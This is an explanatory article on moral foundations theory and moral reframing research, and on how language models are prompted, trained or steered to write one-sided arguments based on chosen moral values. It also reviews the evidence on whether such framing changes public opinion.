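# One-sided moral arguments written by language models, and their effect on public deliberation

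## Moral foundations and arguing from other people's values

A one-sided moral argument gives the reasons for a policy, omits or plays down the reasons against it, and rests the case on a moral value such as fairness, loyalty or purity. Campaigners and preachers have always made such arguments. Language models now write them within seconds, for either side of most disputes and based on whichever value the user names. This raises the questions of whether the choice of value changes anyone's mind, and how a large supply of such text affects public deliberation, the exchange of reasons among citizens and officials through which the public forms its views on policy.

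A language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. The user supplies a prompt, which is an instruction or question with any background material, and the program continues from there a word or part of a word at a time. A user who types "Write 200 words in favour of a carbon tax for a reader who cares most about loyalty to country" has chosen both the conclusion and the value to appeal to before the program generates anything.

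The idea that it matters which moral value an argument appeals to comes from psychology and predates language models. It depends on a theory about what people treat as moral issues and on a set of experiments in which people wrote the arguments. Both the theory and the experiments have since come into question.

### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out moral foundations theory in 2004, drawing on the anthropologist Richard Shweder's work on how moral judgment varies between cultures. They argued that moral judgments come mostly from fast intuitions, which people then justify by reasoning. In their account, people are born prepared to have several kinds of moral intuition, and culture shapes what triggers each kind. Haidt and Joseph first listed four kinds, concerning suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Later versions of the theory divided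 hierarchy into loyalty and authority, making five basic moral concerns, called moral foundations.

*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a table of everyday triggers for the moral foundations. Care is concern for suffering, and baby seals and cute cartoon characters both trigger it. Fairness is concern about cheating and reciprocity, which even a broken vending machine can trigger. Loyalty is what people feel towards a sports team or a nation. Authority is the respect they give to bosses and eminent professionals. Purity, which many writers call sanctity, starts from disgust at waste and disease and extends to chastity, piety and cleanliness. Someone who thinks it wrong to leave rubbish in a churchyard, even where nobody will ever see it, is probably responding to purity. Psychologists call care and fairness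 the individualizing foundations because they concern the rights and welfare of individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these help to hold a group together.

The list of foundations has kept changing. Haidt proposed a sixth, liberty, meaning resentment of domination, after economic conservatives complained that the theory had misdescribed their idea of fairness. By fairness they meant that people should get what they have earned, but the theory's questions were mostly about equal treatment. A revised questionnaire from 2023 addresses this complaint by scoring equality and proportionality separately, though it has no scale for liberty. Other researchers have proposed adding honour, ownership and honesty.

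Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues formally published in 2011. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered, are to whether an act is right or wrong. They also rate how much they agree with a series of moral statements. A respondent's score on each foundation is the average of their answers to the items for that foundation. The standard form has 30 scored items. In an extra item, respondents rate whether being good at maths is relevant to being moral, and researchers exclude those who answer that it is.

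American liberals score high on care and fairness and markedly lower on the three "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. This means that conservatives give the binding foundations more weight than liberals do, not that they put loyalty or purity above care. Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, note later work suggesting that earlier researchers exaggerated how much the two groups differ on the binding foundations.

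### What the critics dispute

Some critics deny that the foundations are distinct. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators argue that every moral judgment is based on perceived harm, so that a person who condemns a "purity" violation believes it has a victim. Other evidence also makes purity look like the weakest foundation. In American and Indian studies, violations of the sacred provoked anger and a range of other feelings more than the disgust people feel at something rotten. Haidt and his colleagues answer that a shorter list is no improvement if it explains less, and that they have always been willing to add or drop foundations. They have some statistical support. Zangari and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which a five-part model fitted people's answers better than two- or three-part models, although the fit was still not very good.

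Researchers also disagree about whether the theory holds across cultures and social groups. Zangari and colleagues consider the cross-cultural evidence strong, mainly because Graham's 2011 data showed the same five-part structure in many countries. Other researchers have found that the questionnaire's structure differs between religious and non-religious respondents, between Black and White respondents, and between cultures. If answers correlate differently in two groups, a difference in the groups' scores is hard to interpret. The theory's defenders have responded with the 2023 questionnaire, which performs better across cultures.

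Whether moral foundations shape politics or politics shapes moral foundations matters more for persuasion than either dispute. Studies that follow the same people over time have found that their politics predict their later moral foundations, but not the reverse. This suggests that people may adopt the values of their political side. If so, a text that appeals to those values could work simply by sounding as if it came from someone on that side.

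The two American parties also don't use clearly different moral language. A 2009 analysis of sermons had suggested that liberal and conservative clergy use different moral language, but when the psychologist Jeremy Frimer repeated and extended it in 2020, about 30% of the results held, and the effects were about 38 times smaller. *Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) examined 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress between 2019 and 2023 and found that Democrats and Republicans used nearly the same kinds of moral language but applied it to different issues.

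### Moral frames, matching and reframing

Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent in a text. A moral frame is the moral foundation on which an argument for a policy rests. For example, an advocate of same-sex marriage can use a fairness frame, saying that all citizens deserve equal treatment, or a loyalty frame, saying that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Moral matching means choosing a frame that suits the reader's values. Moral reframing is moral matching for a reader who opposes the position, so the writer argues from values typical of those who reject it. Researchers usually compare matched or reframed arguments with a generic message, which argues for the same position but is not fitted to any reader.

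In principle, a moral frame gives readers a reason they can examine and reject, while an emotional appeal tries to make them feel something. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice for purity frames, because disgust is the emotion tied to the purity foundation. Moral matching also differs from microtargeting, which fits a message to personal data about the reader, such as age, party or personality. A campaign can microtarget by age without making a moral argument, and a speaker who has no personal data can still match an audience's values by guessing them. The two practices overlap when someone infers a reader's values from personal data and chooses a frame to suit them. Whether the technique works does not settle whether it is honest to argue from a value one does not share.

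### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard test is a randomised experiment. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes a typical one by the sociologist Robb Willer and his team. They asked people for their opinions on policies such as gun control and a carbon tax, gave them a message supporting a policy, and then asked again. A control group read messages on unrelated subjects. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

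Such a design can measure two effects that are easy to confuse. The text effect is the difference in attitude between people who read the argument and people who read nothing relevant. The match effect is the extra attitude change when the moral frame fits the reader's values, compared with when it does not. If an argument persuades everybody equally whatever its frame, the text effect can be large while the match effect is zero.

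Participants usually mark their agreement on a scale. If it runs from 0 to 100, a text effect of 5 means that readers ended up 5 points closer to full agreement than the control group. Older studies often use a scale from 1 to 5, where one point is a quarter of the range, or 25 points out of 100. To compare studies with different scales, researchers also express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a shift of 6 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Standard deviations can also describe differences between people. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found that Americans one standard deviation more conservative were 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable with relying on driverless cars.

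### The original experiments

Matthew Feinberg and Willer began with the environment. For *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013), they had coders rate how much 51 public-service videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces drew on each of the five foundations. Care scored highest in both. Feinberg and Willer suspected that conservatives were unenthusiastic about environmental causes partly because campaigners kept arguing from care, which appeals more to liberals.

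To test this, they randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. The care text described the destruction of nature and the duty to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment was and the need to clean it, with pictures of a smog-covered city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking dirty water. The control group read a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.39 points higher on pro-environmental attitudes than conservatives in the control group, and 0.60 points higher than those who read the care text. The text made no detectable difference among liberals. The gap between liberals and conservatives was clear in the other two groups but disappeared in the purity group. Support for environmental legislation followed the same pattern, but the difference between conservatives in the purity and control groups was only 0.29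 points and fell short of statistical significance.

Disgust partly explained the effect. Readers of the purity text reported more disgust than readers of the care text, especially if they were conservative. The paper also acknowledges that conservatives may have assumed the writer was conservative, which fits the suspicion that people's moral values follow from their politics.

In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the method to four other disputes and also tested arguments for conservative positions on liberal readers. Each experiment had between 258 and 306 participants. The last column of the table converts the difference into points on a 0 to 100 scale.

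| Position argued for | Reframed text | Compared with | Readers | Difference on 1–5 scale | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity | Fairness text | Conservatives | 0.38 | 9.5 |
| Universal health care | Purity | Fairness text | Conservatives | 0.26 (marginal) | 6.5 |
| High military spending | Fairness | Loyalty and authority text | Liberals | 0.52 | 13 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Fairness text | Conservatives | 0.58 | 14.5 |
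| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Unrelated article | Conservatives | 0.52 | 13 |
| English as official language | Fairness | Unrelated article | Liberals | 0.42 | 10.5 |

These are big differences for a text of around 300 words. The researchers also collected evidence on what caused them. Liberals who read that the military lifts people out of poverty came to see it as promoting fairness, and this statistically accounted for some of their greater support for its budget. In the experiment on official English, the researchers measured values directly with the questionnaire. The fairness text moved people who scored high on fairness by 0.48 points and had no reliable effect on those who scored low.

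The health care and military experiments had no control group, so it is unclear whether the reframed text attracted opponents or the conventional text repelled them. The same-sex marriage experiment did have one, but the 95% confidence interval for the loyalty text's effect on conservatives ran from 0.02 to 1.02, which is compatible with almost no effect or with one of a quarter of the scale. The samples also leaned liberal, and the figures for conservatives are estimates for a person one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. On a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative, that person is at about 4.4 in the 2013 experiment and between 4.5 and 5 in the 2015 experiments. The evidence on conservatives is therefore mostly about people a little right of centre, who are perhaps the easiest to persuade.

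### Why people seldom argue this way

"Moral reframing is not intuitive to people," Willer told Stanford News (2015). Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would persuade conservative opponents, and offered the successful ones a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% drew on loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% argued from care or fairness. 34% wrote something that contradicted conservative values, for example by telling religious readers that their religion should play no part in the law. The results were similar among 84 conservatives who tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, of whom 8% used liberal values and 70% used their own.

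People can recognise the technique more readily than they can practise it. Shown a conventional and a reframed text side by side, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side. Some of those who picked it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives, still would not send it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied this reluctance in 249 American liberals. Those willing to use a reframed message thought it would be effective, while those unwilling worried about integrity. In *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which liberals were also less willing to share on social media a cause they agreed with when the message relied on conservative values.

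People fail to argue from other people's values partly because they lack the skill, which can be taught. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students reframed messages more accurately at the end of a semester that included an online course on dialogue. A language model removes the need for this skill, since the user only has to name the value, and researchers have built systems that choose and apply the frame automatically. Any concern about integrity still has to come from the user, and some users may not have it.

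### Later tests

Later evidence for moral framing is much weaker than the first experiments suggested. In 2016, Wolsko and colleagues reported in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* that right-leaning readers became more pro-environmental after an appeal to patriotism, authority and purity than after an appeal to care and fairness. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work in two preregistered studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and conservative framing did not narrow the political divide in either. Darren Hawkins and colleagues (2026) also found no evidence that fitting political positions to moral foundations shifted support among liberals or conservatives.

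*Green and good*, an experiment on climate messages, came closer to testing the match effect itself because it compared each message with the reader's own endorsement of the foundations. Matching did not increase support for policy, but a mismatch made readers rate the message as less effective, so a badly chosen frame may do harm even where a well-chosen one doesn't help. Huang and colleagues suggest a reason why the binding frames might be less persuasive on climate. Liberal-leaning readers found messages about care and fairness more credible than messages about loyalty, authority or purity. The difference was smaller among conservative-leaning readers, but credibility was associated with support for action regardless of readers' political leaning.

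Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg, ran a large trial of climate messaging. They first retested three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found little sign of persuasion. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. These figures are averages over everyone, while the 2015 figures are estimates for one side of the political spectrum, so the comparison is not exact. But an estimate from part of a sample of 300 is imprecise, and imprecise estimates that get published tend to be large. A reasonable guess for the effect of a single text on a familiar issue is nearer to 3 points than to 13.

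At least one later result is positive. In two experiments with a total of 4,138 participants, Willer and his collaborators described a presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform. The candidate won more support when he justified the platform by patriotism, family and respect for tradition than when he justified it by equality and social justice, and the gain came from conservatives and moderates. But participants were judging a person, and a candidate who talks about family and country also tells voters something about himself. That may be why the frame worked for him when it so often fails for a policy presented without a candidate.

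The lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections* ask students why reframing seems to work if the evidence for moral differences between groups is weak. The replications suggest that it often doesn't work, which is part of the answer. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) offer another part in *Red, blue, and morally alike*. They tailored climate messages to the moral value each participant put first, not the one presumed from the participant's ideology, and they conclude that reframing works when it does not rest on incorrect assumptions about the reader. A campaigner who sends purity messages to people because they are conservative is presuming their values from their ideology, and may be wrong about a particular reader.

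It takes people a lot of work to find out what each person values and argue from it. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested this approach in a field experiment on abortion with 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England and 1,034 voters. The canvassers listened for the values a voter expressed and built their appeal on those, without a data file of moral scores. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed voters' views on policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations about abortion had found no change in attitudes.

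It is unclear how much of this result came from the moral frame. Kalla told KFF Health News that the crucial elements of such canvassing are listening without judgment and sharing one's own story, and voters may warm to the cause simply because someone has listened patiently to them on a painful subject. Still, it is the most favourable result for moral reframing outside survey experiments, and the canvassers got it by asking voters about their values instead of inferring them from party.

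## How a language model is made to argue from a chosen moral foundation

Since 2022, researchers have automated the canvasser's task of turning a voter's values into an argument. The earliest system searched news articles for sentences with suitable moral content and joined them together. Later systems generate new text from an instruction, and some researchers have recently altered the model itself.

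### One policy, five frames

Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its last lead water pipes at public expense. The pipes run under the older streets, where the council laid them decades ago. They release lead into the tap water, lead harms children's development, and new pipes would stop the contamination. Here is a case for replacement from each of the five foundations.

| Foundation | Argument | Moral premise |
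|---|---|---|
| Care | Lead from these pipes is harming children. We can protect them, so we must. | Protect the vulnerable from harm. |
| Fairness | Families in the older streets drink lead while everyone else drinks clean water. The whole town deserves the same supply. | Treat people equally. |
| Loyalty | The families in the older streets are our neighbours, and this town looks after its own. | Stand by members of your community. |
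| Authority | The council laid these pipes and answers for the water. A council that expects respect must do its duty. | Those in charge must fulfil the duties of their office. |
| Purity | Lead is fouling the water we drink and wash our babies in. Get the filth out. | Keep what enters the body clean. |

Each argument uses a selection of the same facts about the pipes and connects them to the conclusion with a different moral premise. Somebody who is not persuaded by an appeal to equal treatment may still want the town to take care of its own residents.

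All five arguments are one-sided, whatever their moral foundation, because they leave out what the work would cost and whether household filters would protect the children sooner. The same foundation can also support the opposing side. For example, an opponent could argue from fairness that people who have already paid to replace their own pipes should not have to pay for everyone else's.

The frames also overlap more than the table suggests. The purity argument mentions babies and a poison, so a reader could reasonably take it as an argument from care. Every method described below has this problem.

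### Finding sentences and filtering them

Project Debater, IBM's computer debating system, finds claims and evidence in a news archive and arranges them into a speech. Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) added a moral filter to it in *The Moral Debater*. The user enters a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations. The system then runs four searches over 400 million news articles and retrieves 10,000 sentences for each search. One search looks only for the topic. Two look for the topic near words that signal a cause, and one of these also requires words that express sentiment. The last looks for words such as "survey" and "research", which suggest evidence.

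A classifier labels each sentence with the moral foundations it appears to express. The system discards any sentence with no label or with a label the user did not ask for. Project Debater's own tools then pick out the claims and evidence from what remains, and drop duplicates and anything that argues for the opposing side. They group the rest by theme and turn each group into a paragraph.

The output is a compilation and reads like one. One argument against globalization opens with the statement that "the crowd raised four issues" and then works through them. The version built from binding foundations includes the complaint that old traditions are giving way to individualism, while the individualizing version starts with gender inequality.

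The system depends on the classifier, which was hard to train because only 220 arguments had suitable human labels. The researchers kept those for testing and trained the classifier on 230,000 short argumentative texts from Reddit. These texts already had automatic labels for the aspects of the topic they discussed, and the researchers used a lexicon to translate those aspects into moral foundations. For example, a text on school uniforms that mentioned obedience would be labelled "authority". When two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels, at least one of them accepted 77, but both accepted only 44.

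On the 220 test arguments, the classifier reached a macro F1 score of 0.40 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five foundations. An earlier classifier trained on tweets scored 0.28 on the same test, so 0.40 is an improvement but still low. For authority, the newer classifier found 74% of the true cases, but only 23% of its authority labels were correct.

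To see whether the filter changed the finished texts, two of the researchers read all 60 generated arguments and marked the passages that reflected each foundation.

| Foundation found in the text | Binding requested | Individualizing requested | Nothing requested (uncontrolled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 16% | 17% | 11% |
| Fairness | 17% | 36% | 21% |
| Loyalty | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Authority | 47% | 35% | 54% |
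| Purity | 9% | 6% | 10% |

The filter raised the share of care and fairness but not that of the binding foundations. Care and fairness together made up 53% of the moral content when the user requested them and 32% when the user requested nothing. Loyalty, authority and purity together made up 66% when the user requested them and 68% with no request, and authority alone was less common when the binding foundations were requested. Policy news is full of laws, courts and officials, which may be why authority dominates unless something removes it.

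Alshomary and colleagues then recruited six people through a freelancing site, three firmly liberal and three firmly conservative according to a quiz from the Pew Research Center. Each read a binding, an individualizing and an uncontrolled argument for each side of ten issues and ranked the three by effectiveness, with 1 as the best. The mean rank was 1.72 for individualizing arguments, 2.08 for uncontrolled ones and 2.20 for binding ones. The gap of 0.36 between individualizing and uncontrolled arguments has a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.57. Conservatives preferred individualizing arguments more clearly than liberals did, with mean ranks of 1.63 and 1.80.

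The six raters tended to prefer the care and fairness texts, but six people are too few to show what liberals or conservatives in general prefer, even with 120 rankings. The raters also judged how effective an argument seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds. The low ranking of the binding arguments is even harder to interpret, because their moral content was almost the same as that of the uncontrolled ones. There is stronger evidence that the filter moved text towards care and fairness, with little or no loss of relevance or coherence in the researchers' own ratings.

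A system of this kind can only return what someone has already written, so it cannot assemble a purity-based argument for a carbon tax if no journalist has ever made one.

### Prompting with examples

In *How convincing are AI-generated moral arguments for climate action?*, Nisbett and Spaiser (2023) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the arguments. They wrote example statements for six categories: the five moral foundations, with care renamed "compassion", and their own category, "good ancestors", meaning the duty to leave later generations a planet they can live on. They gave GPT-3 these examples along with keywords describing each foundation. They set the model's temperature, which controls how often it selects less probable words, to 0.7, high enough for the output to vary.

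Nisbett and Spaiser then picked statements from the output by hand. For each category, the survey usually had two statements from GPT-3 and one they had written. Each category had a negative version, about the damage from inaction, and a positive version, about the benefits of action. Half of the 371 UK respondents rated the negative statements and half rated the positive ones, from 1 (least convincing) to 6. They also said whether each statement applied to climate policy and whether it was new to them.

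GPT-3 generated all of the top-rated statements. The winner, with an average of 5.38, was "The Earth is our only home, and we have a responsibility to protect it." This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because GPT-3 had about twice as many entries as humans did, and its entries were the best of a larger batch. Nisbett and Spaiser say they did not aim for a systematic comparison.

Respondents found the human statements the most novel. Across the survey, statements that seemed more novel tended to be less convincing, with correlations of around −0.26. GPT-3 may have done well because it clearly stated familiar arguments, which people already accept.

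Among the negative statements, compassion and fairness both averaged 5.1, purity 4.9, good ancestors 4.7, and loyalty and authority 4.5. Left-leaning respondents found the arguments more convincing overall, but compassion and fairness scored highest among right-leaning respondents too. "Right-leaning" here meant 5 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, so the group included people in the middle. Still, the result agrees with that from the six raters of the Moral Debater, and neither is what one would predict if conservatives were persuaded mainly by appeals to loyalty and authority.

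The statements for different foundations overlapped, even though GPT-3 had clear examples to follow. The best-rated purity statement said that limiting warming would save thousands of species from extinction, which has little to do with disgust or contamination. The best-rated authority statement warned of conflict and mass migration. Some of the loyalty and authority statements were partly about economic gains. A low score for authority may therefore mean that people don't care about authority or that these were poor arguments from authority, and the survey results don't show which. The survey also had no control group and did not measure support for any policy.

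### Instructions and conversations

More recent models don't need examples. A one-line instruction naming the foundation is enough, and the user can even let the model work out which foundation to use. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one model tries to change another's answer to a moral problem. One version of the persuading model's instructions suggests "moral reframing", which means working out the other party's core values from the conversation and then explaining how one's own view is consistent with them. The same instruction could be used, almost unchanged, for a model arguing with a person.

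Software can put a person's questionnaire results into the prompt before the conversation begins. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o to fit conversations about transgender rights to each participant's moral foundations. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT fit messages to psychological profiles.

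Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, measured how far a prompt can shift a model's scores on a moral questionnaire. They gave six fairly small models the Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36. They inserted a short description of a person before the questions. One described somebody who cares above all that nobody suffers needlessly and that everyone is treated fairly. The other described somebody who values loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and preserving what earlier generations built.

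Switching from the individualizing description to the binding one raised the binding scores and lowered the individualizing ones. The two shifts totaled between 20 and 33 points out of a possible 60 in the three models that passed the questionnaire's attention check. Two of the other three models had shifts below 2 points. A prompt can therefore change a model's answers substantially, provided that the model is capable enough to understand the prompt and the question. However, a model that gives the expected questionnaire answers about loyalty might still write a poor argument from it.

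### Training and steering from the inside

A prompt that instructs a model to argue from a particular value has to be included in every request. Developers can instead alter the model itself so that it favours the value without an instruction. Much of the research on altering models in this way is from 2026, and most of it has used small models.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) trains a small add-on for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart. The training method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of contrasting answers and adjusts the add-on until the model is more likely to give the answer that expresses the target value. The original model doesn't change, so an operator can swap one add-on for another.

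In *Geometry of Values* (2026), fine-tuned small Llama models took the intended side in more than 98% of artificial test cases and more than 90% of cases written by people. The project also tested a shortcut called a task vector, which is the difference between a model's internal weights before and after training. Adding or subtracting this difference can reverse which of two values a model puts first, and it preserved at least 80% of full training's performance.

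Activation steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is running. Each layer of a language model converts its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for texts that express a concept and for texts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, *v*. While the model processes a prompt or generates text, they add a multiple of it to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

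*h′ = h + αv*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built vectors for all five foundations in 14 models, using about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's questionnaire score on the target foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to steering strength. This is good evidence that the vectors affect moral answers, but a rise in the loyalty score, for example, doesn't show that the steering changed only loyalty.

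Steering a model towards one moral foundation can also strengthen others. When Andersen and Dichas steered Google's Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Steering it away from loyalty should have lowered the loyalty score but raised it by 1.0. Two Qwen models gave nearly the same score to every foundation under this steering. Andersen and Dichas built each steering vector from a single pair of sentences and tried only one layer, so a more careful construction might work better.

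*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) provides the most relevant test because it examines written reasoning. Xu and Sun compared Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built a steering vector for each framework in three models, then had the models respond to moral dilemmas that weren't used to build the vectors. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework.

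Prompting for either the Kantian or the utilitarian framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, shifting the gap between them by 0.75 to 1 point. Adding either framework's vector instead moved both scores in the same direction, and the effects of the two vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. At the stronger setting, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in between a twentieth and a third of cases.

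Simple algebra helps to explain this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a distinguishing part:

*v*(Kantian) = *s* + *d*
*v*(utilitarian) = *s* − *d*

Here *s* is the average of the two vectors and *d* is half the difference between them. Only *d* can steer the model toward one framework rather than the other, and it made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework, so adding either vector mostly made the model more philosophical. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so its weakness is in separating concepts that have a lot in common.

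Xu and Sun did not test moral foundations, but people who score high on loyalty, authority or purity also tend to score high on the other two. In the Norwegian survey that Andersen and Dichas used for comparison, the correlations between the three were between 0.64 and 0.67. A loyalty vector may well be mostly a general vector for these three "binding" foundations.

*Where Paths Split* (2026) describes an attempt at finer control, using edits to a model's internals meant to produce a chosen mixture of moral reasoning, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% duty-based. A scorer estimates the mixture in the finished text. For a campaigner who only wants an argument from loyalty, naming loyalty in the prompt is easier than steering and, on current evidence, more precise. A developer can also train a value into a model, and because that value does not appear in the prompt, a user may not know it is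 there.

### Checking that the frame is there

The easiest way to check a text's moral frame is to count words from a list, so that "betray" counts towards loyalty and "obey" towards authority. Anyone can inspect such a list, but this method ignores context. One test argument for the Moral Debater was that Christianity offers hope and teaches people to help the poor. Human annotators labelled it as care, a word-list method assigned it all five foundations, and the Moral Debater's classifier labelled it as authority and loyalty.

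Researchers increasingly use language models to do the labelling. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with word lists on 213 news headlines that people had rated for sentiment and emotion. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.28 for word lists.

Moral foundations were much harder to identify. On 16,123 Reddit comments, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.53 for care but only 0.19 for purity and 0.17 for the proportionality side of fairness. Its accuracy was at least 90% for each foundation, but this is weak evidence of skill because most comments don't express any given foundation, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a study that reports only the accuracy of its moral labels still deserves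 suspicion.

These scores are all measured against the labels of human coders, who disagree with each other. When Alshomary and colleagues checked their training labels, the two readers' agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of a classifier's apparent errors are probably cases where the right answer is unclear.

Factor analysis uses readers' responses instead of the text. If three statements share a loyalty frame, people who find one convincing should tend to find the other two convincing. Nisbett and Spaiser tested whether their respondents' ratings fell into the six intended groups. They found these groups in the ratings of the negative statements, and the fit improved without two of the statements. They did not find them in the ratings of the positive statements, so they used the best-rated statement to represent each category. Their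 ranking of the positive frames is therefore based on only six statements.

Xu and Sun's experiment suggests a stricter check, which is to score a text on every foundation and compare it with a text written for a rival foundation. The purity argument about the lead pipes should score higher on purity than the care argument, and lower on care. The percentages in the table above show that the Moral Debater's binding arguments would have failed a check like this against the uncontrolled ones.

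### What models favour without an instruction

Most people who ask for a persuasive text don't name a moral foundation, so the one they get depends on the model's own tendencies. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

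On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests this may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for, but did not test this. For most of the companies, the more capable models were further from the human average than the less capable ones. The companies have since replaced these models, so the direction of the finding matters more than its size.

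Not every model fits this pattern, and small changes to the test or prompt can alter it. In Andersen and Dichas's tests, Gemma 4 scored about 6 points above the Norwegian average on both care and fairness, consistent with Kirgis's results. But Qwen3-14B also scored well above the Norwegian average on purity, at 26.7 against 20.0. Reversing the order of the answer scale roughly halved both models' distance from the human profile. Adding a short prompt that described a typical Norwegian respondent, but not how Norwegians answer, had about the same effect.

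Ratings of scenarios may also be a poor guide to what a model writes. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) used three models to generate 134,136 attacks on press releases from ten American agencies, most of them concerned with defence. The instructions specified one of 23 persuasion techniques, such as exaggeration or name-calling, but no moral foundation. They then used a word list to measure how the attacks' moral vocabulary was divided among the foundations.

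| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Care ranks at or near the top for all three models, which agrees with Kirgis. Fairness does not, and loyalty ranks far higher than it did in the scenario ratings. The subject matter may account for some of this, because words like "protect" and "security" typically count towards care in such lists, and an attack on a defence agency is bound to contain them. The technique also affected word choice. GPT-4's share of authority words rose to 0.42 when it was told to appeal to authority, though Gemma 2 still used more care words than authority words under the same instruction.

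Nisbett and Spaiser found something similar when they asked GPT-3 for climate arguments without mentioning morality. It listed heatwaves, public health and economic damage. The arguments rarely made an explicit moral appeal, and any moral content concerned harm and authority. Care is the foundation that recurs most consistently in this evidence. Purity is almost absent from the agency attacks, so someone who wants a purity argument will probably have to ask for one.

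## Whether the moral frame adds persuasive force

A language model will usually produce a recognisable fairness or loyalty argument when asked for one. It is harder to establish whether the choice of moral frame affects how much readers change their views. The studies are easy to misread, because a researcher who reports that a personalized message "worked" may have compared it with no message, an ordinary argument for the same policy, or a message meant for a different kind of reader.

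### Three quantities and an example

Suppose a randomised experiment measures support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Write *Ȳ* for the average support in a group. The three comparisons are then:

- text effect = *Ȳ*(framed argument) − *Ȳ*(nothing relevant)
- gain over a generic message = *Ȳ*(framed argument) − *Ȳ*(generic message)
- match effect = *Ȳ*(matched frame) − *Ȳ*(mismatched frame)

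The table shows how far two texts might move two groups of readers, compared with similar people who read nothing relevant. All the numbers are invented.

| | Fairness text | Loyalty text |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4 points | 2 points |
| Conservatives | 2 points | 3 points |

Every entry is a text effect. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, readers move by an average of (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points if each group gets the text that suits it, and (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 points if each gets the other text. The match effect is the difference, 1.5 points.

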